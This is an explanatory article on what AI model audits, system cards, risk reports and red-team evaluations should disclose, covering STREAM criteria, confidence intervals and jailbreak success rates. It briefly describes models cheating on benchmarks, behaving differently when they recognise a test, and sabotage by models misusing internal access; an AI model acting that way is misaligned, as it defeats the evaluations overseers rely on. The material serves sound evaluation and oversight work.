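# Reporting standards for AI model audits, red-team evaluations and acceptable-risk judgements

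## What do audits, red-team evaluations and risk judgements report?

Companies that build large AI models test them, invite outsiders to attack them, and publish reports on the results. Someone, usually inside the company, then judges the remaining risk small enough to proceed. Reporting standards are rules, or proposals for rules, on what those reports should say about the testers' methods and findings, who the testers were and who paid them, and what measure of acceptability the final decision relied on. The practice is young, and evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026 said that no standards govern what such reports include or omit.

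### The tests and the documents

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, using a defined task and a scoring rule. Examples include a set of 200 virology questions with an answer key and a simulated office in which graders count how often a model lies. In a *red-team evaluation*, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail, so the outcome depends heavily on who attacks and for how long. Developers run both types in-house and also bring in third parties.

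An *audit* is an assessment of a model, system or company against stated criteria, by someone independent of its developer. The literature often uses the word more loosely. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes what auditors should disclose, uses "audit" for any formalized evaluation process and "evaluation" for the underlying procedure, such as a benchmark or an uplift study. Distinguishing the two is also useful under the stricter definition, because an auditor who runs no tests can still find that a company's tests fell short of the criteria.

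The developer writes the *model report*, often called a "model card" or "system card", which covers one model's tests and safeguards for customers, researchers, officials and the public. The developer also writes the *risk report*, which argues for an overall level of risk based on capabilities, threats and safeguards. An *external review* is an outside party's published assessment of whether the developer's report supports its conclusions. It serves the public, and also the developer's staff and board, who may have no other independent opinion.

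### From model cards to risk reports

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when researchers found that they made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. The card therefore breaks results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a serious failure. It has nine headings, from the model's details and intended use through metrics, data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. None of the headings requires the developer to declare the model safe enough. A buyer, a regulator or a person affected by the model would read the card and judge whether the model suits the purpose at hand.

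A model rarely works alone, though. Meta made that point in February 2022 in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which presented a prototype "system card" for Instagram feed ranking. The same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a model card would describe neither product. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) set out the technical proposal behind the prototype in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, calling for an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. A month after Meta's publication, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, used the same name differently, for a scorecard showing the outcome of a formal audit against 56 criteria.

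Meta's sense of "system card" became the usual one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from 2023, cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration and covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. It also describes red-teaming by more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured people with higher education or industry experience, most of them with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected how the experts interpreted particular risks. Large developers now often publish a system card with each new model, but the cards can give little detail about how the developers reached their results, as NPR reported.

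Risk reports grew out of a difficulty with system cards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had tied its safeguards to *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which it had to provide stronger protection. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that by early 2026 it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached one of these thresholds, for automating AI research, without assessments more subjective than it liked. So it also wrote out an argument about the danger itself. A pilot report in 2025 dealt with sabotage, meaning a model's misuse of its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that October. Anthropic released a second sabotage report in February 2026, which METR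 (2026) reviewed in March.

Later that February, Anthropic made the format regular. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and weighs safeguards together with capabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft such a report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy requires external review only when a model can automate AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for a public reader to assess its conclusions, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review. METR reviewed one section of the February report, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disputes that the section adequately supports its conclusion. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*,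 by the blogger thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the second report, from August.

When developers moved from model cards to risk reports, they took over from readers the job of deciding whether a model was acceptable. The reader of a risk report checks the developer's reasoning.

### From a test result to an estimate of risk

That reasoning has five stages, which a hypothetical example illustrates. A developer tests its model with 200 questions on laboratory virology. Red-teamers then attack the filters meant to stop the model from answering dangerous requests. The developer rates the *residual risk* (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) as "low" and releases the model.

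| Stage | In the invented case | What the step to the next stage rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model answers 68% of the questions correctly, specialists 40%; filters stop 97% of the red-teamers' requests | Empirical: whether the tests measure the real ability and the real protection |
| Finding about capability or safeguard | The model could give expert help in a laboratory; the filters block most misuse | Mostly empirical: who would attack and with what success; but someone chooses which harms to count |
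| Estimate of risk | Release adds little to the chance of a biological attack | Normative in where someone draws the line; after that, a matter of comparing |
| Comparison with a threshold | The added risk falls below the company's limit | Normative: whether staying below the limit is reason enough |
| Decision to accept | The company releases the model | |

To interpret the 68%, a reader would need to know what the questions asked, whether the answers were already on the internet, who the specialists were and how long they had. They would also need to know about *elicitation*, the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. If testers made little effort, 68% is a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, exists largely to get testers to report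 such details.

A report can also mislead by leaving out tests that the developer ran. Suppose a developer ran six biology evaluations, the model beat the specialists on four, and the published report covers only the other two. Every number in the report would be correct, but readers would underestimate the model's abilities. Staufer and colleagues make this general point about selective reporting, and add that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what the reports include. Disclosing the selection is a partial defence. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI told readers that it had cherry-picked the sample outputs to illustrate particular harms.

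Anthropic's February report gives a real example of this step. In a controlled trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control score, below the threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. However, reaching the threshold would have taken a score of 70%, which is well inside the range from 50% to 76%, so the trial alone could hardly settle whether the model reached it. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It also disclosed that it had not repeated the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, and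 had used the older model's figures. Without the margin of error and that disclosure, readers would have thought the result was much firmer than it was.

An attacker's chance of success depends on more than the 97%. If each request has an independent 3% chance of getting past the filters, someone who rewords a single question fifty times will get an answer with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, about 78%, but someone who needs thirty different answers and has one try at each has practically no chance. Neither calculation applies if a jailbreak (a way of asking that defeats the safeguards) works on every question. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject. Readers of the invented report therefore need to know what the percentage counts, how hard the red-teamers tried, and whether any one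 method kept working.

Red-team results for a filter apply only to the traffic that passes through it, so the filter's coverage matters as much as its strength. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* uses the August 2026 Risk Report to describe a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on a large body of contractor traffic. The February 2026 report, which described those classifiers as a main safeguard, came out about nine months into that gap.

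The next step, from findings to an estimate of risk, is the weakest of the empirical steps. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to infer from strong test scores how much Claude would help someone with a months-long project. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, it has to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and cannot get from text. If tacit knowledge is the real barrier, a model that does well on written questions adds little danger. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One man's success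 with chemistry is weak evidence about growing viruses, but it is enough to show that a report should state which side of the dispute its estimate assumes.

### From an estimate to a verdict

Even a perfect estimate leaves open whether a risk is "low". Suppose ten groups a year would try to build a pathogen, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and 2 in 10,000 with it. The yearly chance of an attack then rises from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. The developer can truthfully write that release adds a tenth of a percentage point, and a critic that it doubles the risk. If an attack would kill a million people, release adds about 1,000 expected deaths a year.

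The evidence does not settle whether the model should be released. A company with a *risk threshold*, a stated level of risk above which it will not proceed, of 1 in 100 a year would release this model, while a company with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not. The *normative step* is the move from a finding about risk to a verdict on whether that risk is acceptable. It relies on a *value standard*, which is a view of which harms count, how much and for whom. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, includes this step in the definition of safety by defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. He treats likelihood and severity as the measurable side of risk, and acceptability as a social matter that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. He also doubts that the measurable side is purely objective, because so many of the uncertainties are hard to quantify.

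The normative step in the February report takes up two sentences of the summary. Anthropic rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. It then concludes that its continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. A later part of the report names some of these, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. Someone who doubts that the world benefits from Anthropic's place at the frontier could accept every measurement in the report and still reject this conclusion. The company's policy calls for the risk-benefit determination as a separate item, which helps readers find where the report moves from estimating risks to weighing them against benefits.

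When a risk is tiny by any measure, people with very different values will reach the same verdict, so it hardly matters whether a report states its standard for acceptable risk. Stating the standard matters more as risk ratings rise. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers need to know how much risk each term covers, which benefits the company weighed against that risk, and who made the decision. Habli would give the people exposed to the risk, or a regulator on their behalf, a meaningful part in that decision. The approval procedure in Anthropic's policy provides for comments from trusted outside experts, but the chief executive and the Responsible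 Scaling Officer make the decision.

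## What should a report say about how a model was tested?

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly and that human experts scored 60%. Readers can't conclude from these two percentages alone that the model has overtaken the experts. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists in detail what else the developer should publish.

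*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories. The three lead authors separately reworked an older checklist by a co-author, Luca Righetti, merged their versions, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a near-final version on two recent model reports to check whether different readers would give the same marks.

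The team started with chemistry and biology because security and law-enforcement specialists have long studied misuse there, and because there seems to be more agreement on capability thresholds than in many other areas. Within those fields it covered only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. For uplift studies, such as Anthropic's trial of weapons planning with and without a model, STREAM has only preliminary advice. Draft US guidance on uplift studies went out for comment in November 2026, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST is the US standards agency, and "SI" is short for super intelligence.)

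Each STREAM criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A developer gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, a full point for adding all or most of the rest, and otherwise nothing. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so only about 20 of the 28 usually apply to a single test. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives enough information for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion that applies. Full marks are not evidence that the test was good, because a developer can fully describe a bad test.

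### What STREAM requires

| Category (criteria) | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability tested; the attacker, type of misuse and model abilities of concern; whether the score could be strong evidence; a sample question and answer | Why the test suits the threat, and its limits; which scores would rule the ability in or out, and when the developer set them; whether the sample is typical |
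| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded, with what instructions and how reliably | How the testers picked any subset; unusual scoring; quality checks on the key; how they settled grading disagreements; a statistic for agreement |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompting, sampling and tools in outline | Estimated gap between the tested and released models; how hard the testers tried; prompt design, fine-tuning data, limits on time and text length |
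| Results (3) | A representative score; a measure of uncertainty; results under other major conditions, or a statement that there are none | Why that statistic; number of runs; exact figures for the other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | Number, qualifications and scores of the human participants, their time and resources; or a reason for having none, and another comparison | Recruitment, incentives and uncertainty in the human score; or supporting detail for the alternative |
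| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its effect on decisions; what evidence would have changed it; likely improvement soon; time for reflection; disagreements | Weight of each test; whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance; when a threshold might fall; rough number of days; how the team handled disagreements |

A report should say whom the developer is worried about, because readers can learn little from a biology score without knowing that. In the sample text McCaslin and colleagues wrote for each of their criteria, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science education, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. If laboratory technique is the main barrier for such people, troubleshooting questions are a sensible test.

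The sample also shows that a test can be much better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score below 60%, the level of human novices in the sample, is therefore strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, while a score of 60% or more only means that further testing is needed. The developer should set the threshold before running the test, because anyone who has already seen the score can choose a threshold to fit it.

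Test construction has the most criteria because errors can enter a score at many points. A subset of unusually hard questions lowers the score. A rigid answer key can mark a correct answer wrong for using different units. For its o3 model report, OpenAI changed a published benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. The change is reasonable, but readers who don't know about it will compare the result with scores from an easier test. Automatic grading also introduces bias, since researchers have found models giving higher marks to models of the same family. The criteria therefore require reports to name the grading model, show a sample of its instructions and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

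The elicitation criteria exist because technique can change a score so much. McCaslin and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and scaffolding (software that runs a model through a task in stages) each raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. Developers therefore often test a version without safeguards to approximate what an attacker with a working jailbreak would have. But removing safeguards can damage the model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher, so it is worth reporting both versions' scores.

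The results category includes results under different conditions partly because developers have an incentive to publish the most flattering one. In the sample text, an invented model averages 47.3% with standard prompting and reaches 63.7% with extra scaffolding, longer limits and the best of five attempts. The invented experts score 62%, so a developer could truthfully report either that the model scores well below experts or that it scores slightly above them.

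Human participants, like models, need conditions that bring out their best performance. If they are hurried or badly paid, they will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The sample experts had eight hours, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores. A developer with no human baseline can use another comparison, such as an earlier model, though McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

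Of STREAM's requirements, those on interpreting results bear most directly on the decision. The developer has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and forecast how much better prompting or tools might raise the model's performance over the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download and modify, the forecast must also cover 12 to 24 months. The developer must disclose how long its staff had to consider the results, because in past releases they had only hours or days. It must also disclose notable disagreements. In the sample text, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, and the company explains how it dealt with each objection. These disclosures are valuable but the hardest for an outsider to verify. A reader can often check the number of questions against the published benchmark, but has no comparable way to find out how many team members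 objected.

### What a score of 62 out of 100 can show

Suppose the 62% from the opening example came from 100 questions. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095,

or about 52% to 72%. These are the rates of success, on questions of the same kind, that fit reasonably well with the observed score. The experts' 60% is well inside the interval, so the test cannot show that the model beats them. Nor can the developer claim that the model is no better than the experts, since a true rate of 70% would fit the result too.

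A reader needs the number of questions to work this out. The margin is more than 13 points with 50 questions and about 2 points with 2,300, roughly the number needed to separate 62% from 60%. That calculation treats the experts' 60% as exact, but their score has a margin of error too. The sample baseline in STREAM comes from 15 experts and has a margin of about 10 points either way. If the same margin applied here, and the two errors were independent, the model's 2-point lead would have a margin of about 14 points. Adding questions to the model's test would then help only a little, and the developer would do better to recruit more experts. Readers could not spot this problem if the report described the comparison group only as "experts" and didn't say how many there were.

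The number of attempts can change the result even more. If every question is equally hard and testers count a question as correct when any of five attempts succeeds, a score of 62% corresponds to a success rate of only about 18% per attempt (1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63). If 62% is instead the rate for single attempts, five attempts would give more than 99%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true gap would be smaller, but a reader who doesn't know which figure the developer reported could badly overestimate or underestimate the model. Which figure matters depends on the threat. Five attempts help an attacker who can recognise the right answer much more than one who would have to test each answer in a laboratory.

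The model version also matters. If the developer tested an early version and the released model is 8 points better, the released model would typically score about 70 out of 100. That score has an interval of about 61% to 79%, whose lower end is just above the experts' 60%. The answer to the original question would change, but readers couldn't tell that from the published figures.

Finally, suppose the developer had announced that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level ability. A score of 58% would meet that criterion, although its interval extends to about 68%. The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model scored 50% or less. A report therefore needs to give the rule-out level and say whether it applies to the score or to the top of the interval. STREAM covers the level but does not explicitly require reports to say which of the two it applies to. Without the level, readers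 cannot tell whether 62% narrowly missed it or whether the developer would have called any score reassuring.

Even a published interval can mislead, depending on what it measures. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute defines the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Its example is 83 correct answers out of 100, with an interval of 74% to 89%. McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the evaluators. Their sample answer reports a score of 47.3% over ten runs of the whole benchmark, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The spread between the ten runs would produce an interval of about that width. Repeating the same questions shows how consistent the model is, but gives very little information about how it would do on other questions. On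 a test of 100 questions, a score of 47.3% has a margin of almost 10 points from the choice of questions alone, about twice the margin in the sample answer. The Canadian definition is better for a claim about an ability, and developers who run a benchmark many times should state both kinds of uncertainty. NIST has since developed more precise statistical methods for benchmark scores, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

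### Shorter forms and official guidance

Following STREAM takes a lot of writing, and one could reasonably argue that most developers won't do it. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) complain that model cards take too long to produce and that system cards like OpenAI's are too long and complex for many of the people who need them. They propose a short table that the developer fills in at release and displays wherever people find the model. It lists the languages and types of input and output tested, followed by the ability measured, benchmark, metric and score for each test. It also has a separate part for safety tests and a space for footnotes.

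Dhar and colleagues want every result to include a zero-shot score, for which the model gets no worked examples, so that readers can compare models on equal terms. McCaslin and colleagues care more about the best performance testers can get from a model. The two aims conflict because the same prompt may suit one model badly. Best performance matters more for dangerous abilities, since an attacker will not stick to the standard prompt. The zero-shot rule is also hard to follow. On the sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, six of the nine capability tests have no zero-shot figure. The card also has no field for the number of questions, the confidence interval or a human baseline, so a reader who saw a score of 62% could not judge how much it proved. The card may be detailed enough for someone choosing a model to summarise documents, but not for someone judging a weapons risk.

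Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, doubt the value of forms. They argue that checklists duplicate work and that developers have not widely adopted them. Their software instead builds a record automatically from published results, benchmark descriptions and data about models. The record's fields come from a review of 52 papers and cover five stages of a test, from design to publication. The software also traces every score through up to five levels. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as reported by one outside company.

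Reuel and colleagues add four signals to each record. These show which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, where the documentation has gaps, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether differing scores are comparable. Researchers and policy readers get different views of the same record. The design is permissive, so a half-filled card is still useful, whereas under STREAM a report that fails one criterion is inadequate for independent scrutiny.

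Software can collect only what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments that developers make before a test to separate registration systems. In the running example, their card could show that an outside evaluator got 54% where the developer got 62%, which a form filled in by the developer alone would not reveal, but it could not supply a rule-out level that the developer never wrote down. Somebody still has to fill in the form for high-stakes tests, and the automatic record is most useful for comparing what different parties report.

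Government institutes have mostly written for evaluators in general. Under ISED's guidance, a report should at least give the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, including statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance recommends more disclosure where the possible harm is greater. It also covers details of test data that STREAM leaves out, such as when the questions were written and in what language. The date matters because the answers to some questions change, such as who is prime minister of Canada.

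The Canadian institute belongs to a network of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, which completed its first shared guidance in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its audience as the growing number of third-party evaluators. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on an earlier US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is mainly about running tests well, but it also recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including those of any model that did the grading. It recommends recording which company hosted the tested model too, since the same model may have different abilities on different hosts.

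Its most useful addition to STREAM is the advice to tune prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain questions, and then report the score on those same questions, will overstate its ability on new ones. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning as a starting point, and the rest for the final score. STREAM has no criterion for this separation, and its sample text even describes testers who retried low-scoring questions with new wording. An inflated score is a cautious error when a developer is arguing that a model is safe, but it makes a comparison with experts who had one try unfair. Separating the questions also makes the final score less precise. Of 100 questions, only about 30 would remain for that score, and 19 correct answers out of 30 gives an interval of roughly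 46% to 81%. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions in each set matters more.

The network also wants evaluators to look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and to report when a model remarks that it is being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. STREAM has no criterion for either problem. But the network's guidance leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow every recommendation without saying which score would have led to a different conclusion, so STREAM's criteria on interpretation are still needed even for a test that follows the official guidance.

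None of these documents is a formal standard, and NIST's attempt to start one has made little visible progress. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline, on which the agency took comments until September 2025. NIST still had only the outline when it updated its project page on 30 July 2026. A companion draft on documentation had by then reached a full public version, with templates for describing datasets and models (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). Once finished, the testing draft will go to a US committee, which may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose members can change it.

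Even a finished standard along these lines would not settle what a report should contain. NIST proposes a general framework of terms and processes and does not intend to prescribe methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. A developer could probably comply without publishing a confidence interval. NIST's newer draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a separate document on how organisations can build their own assessments.

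### Withholding details that could help attackers

A serious objection to this disclosure is that a report explaining exactly how testers got dangerous answers out of a model also shows attackers how to do it. Publishing test questions can also harm the test through what evaluators call contamination. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability being tested.

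The objection is stronger for some details than for others. In the example of 62 out of 100, the reader needed the number of questions, the baseline, the number of attempts, the model version and the rule-out level, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from these. The dangerous material is mostly the questions and answers, the jailbreaks and the details of particular pathogens. Comparisons between testing conditions fall in between, because attackers can use a table of how much each technique raised the score to choose which one to try.

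The usual remedy for contamination is to keep some or all of the questions secret. ISED's guidance recommends holding back part of every benchmark so that evaluators can compare scores on the public and secret parts. It is unsettled how much to hold back, but the share probably has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Scale AI and NIST's AI centre took this approach with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the data is held out so that models will never have seen it. NIST also has a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tests.

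When a test is secret, outsiders cannot check its questions for mistakes. ISED proposes varying disclosure by audience. The public would get a description of how experts built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer would get the full details of any weakness in its model. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave hazardous details out of its report without losing marks, provided it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement.

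This is much better than an unexplained gap, but its value depends heavily on the statement's content. McCaslin and colleagues require an attestation "relevant to" the withheld information and do not specify what it must contain. An institute might confirm only that it received a list of 47 jailbreak techniques, or it might confirm that it tried them and judged them as strong as any it knew of. Both statements could satisfy the criterion, but the second should give a reader much more confidence.

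Even a careful institute with no ties to the developer can assess only what it receives, so its statement could be accurate even if the developer had not disclosed a worrying test. Reading a description of a test also will not uncover a grading error or a mislabelled model version. An institute with access to the model could catch some of these mistakes by rerunning a random sample of the questions, but STREAM does not require this.

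The developer also decides what is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues did not want to force developers to disclose proprietary methods or security risks, so a developer can withhold commercial secrets under the same exemption as hazardous biology. One remedy would be for the independent body to also state whether it agrees that publishing the missing details would be dangerous.

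## What should a red-team report add?

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so anyone who has the questions knows what was tested. Red-teamers choose what to try next based on how the last attempt went. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists this interaction between expert and model among the main differences between red-teaming and benchmarks. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes red-teaming as a bespoke activity, with prompts that vary from one exercise to the next. Two teams can therefore test the same model for the same harm and have few prompts in common. No team covers everything, and if a team finds nothing, the safeguards may be good or the testers may have done a poor job. To tell which, a reader needs to know who the testers were, how much effort they put in and everything they tried.

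### The fields and the reasons for them

A report should name the harm or policy under test and give the instructions that the testers received, because those instructions can affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to a single AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models. The attacker succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. On one model, success in the physical-harm category ranged from about 5% to 14%, depending on how precisely the instructions named the harm. Overall, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack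 (1.31).

The result for worked examples is weaker than it looks, because the five original texts differ in more than whether they include examples. Human testers might also respond differently from an AI attacker. But the main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, so a low success rate partly reflects the instructions, and readers need to see those instructions to compare two rates.

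The report should also list the areas nobody tested. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software-security nonprofit, tells testers to set minimum coverage before they start and to report untested categories as findings. Without such a plan, testers tend to cover areas unevenly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises on early chatbots and other language models and found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same harm because it was easy to produce. Harder areas may have gone untested.

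Red-teamers differ widely. In the 2024 review, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. A report should therefore give the number of testers, their expertise, how the organisers recruited them and what they earned for a success. For red-teaming of an AI company's own security, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends settling expertise, team size, duration and access in advance. It also recommends rewarding testers for a thorough search rather than minimal compliance. These details would help readers even when the testers have no ties to the developer.

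Hours and budget are easy to disclose, yet none of the six exercises fully reported them. Feffer and colleagues point out that these figures help attackers far less than examples of harmful output do, and that outsiders need the figures to plan their own tests. Effort can also be the most useful result. If skilled testers needed 200 hours to get past the safeguards, that number is more informative than the fact that they succeeded.

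The next field is the system version, with a list of the safeguards that were on. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that tests of a bare model, a configured system and a set of safeguards can support different conclusions. A success against a model without its filters shows what the model can do, but not how well the filters work. A company may also sell the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on each major deployment separately. It also recommends reporting the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. This rate is important because a filter could do perfectly in a red-team evaluation by blocking every question about biology, which would make the system useless to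 biologists.

The report should also state what counted as a success. In the experiment with 45 sets of instructions, an AI grader scored each response out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. A cut-off of 8 could have produced a much lower success rate from the same responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that testers must use requests for which compliance would meet the definition of success. If half the requests are harmless, a high success rate is no cause for alarm. People disagree about what is harmful, so the report should identify whose definition the graders used.

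The report should also grade each success by severity. Ten rude remarks would give the same success rate as nine rude remarks and one usable set of instructions for a weapon.

The report should count all attempts, including those that failed. The UK's AI Security Institute has made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur. That is about one for every 29 attempts, yet every model was vulnerable. A reader given only one of these results might conclude that the safeguards mostly work, or that they are worthless.

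The count is useful only if the report makes clear what was counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. About 1.2% of prompts produced harmful responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, found only one result with an exact count of both harmful outcomes and trials.

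Finally, the report should set out what the developer fixed and whether anyone tested the fix. In the six early exercises the details of fixes were often missing, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the developer had dealt with a problem. A retest should include new attempts by people who know about the fix and can adapt to it, since repeating the old prompts shows only whether the fix blocks those prompts. Other developers may need the information too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that a flaw in one model may carry over to others, and proposes standard flaw reports that a coordination centre would pass to everyone affected. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes that, as in cybersecurity, the red team should stay within the agreed bounds and the host organisation should keep it informed about disclosure.

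### What zero successes in 300 attempts can show

Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

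Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 failures in a row would be quite unlikely. But at a rate of exactly 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, and Kaur argues that no feasible test would be large enough for harms much rarer than that.

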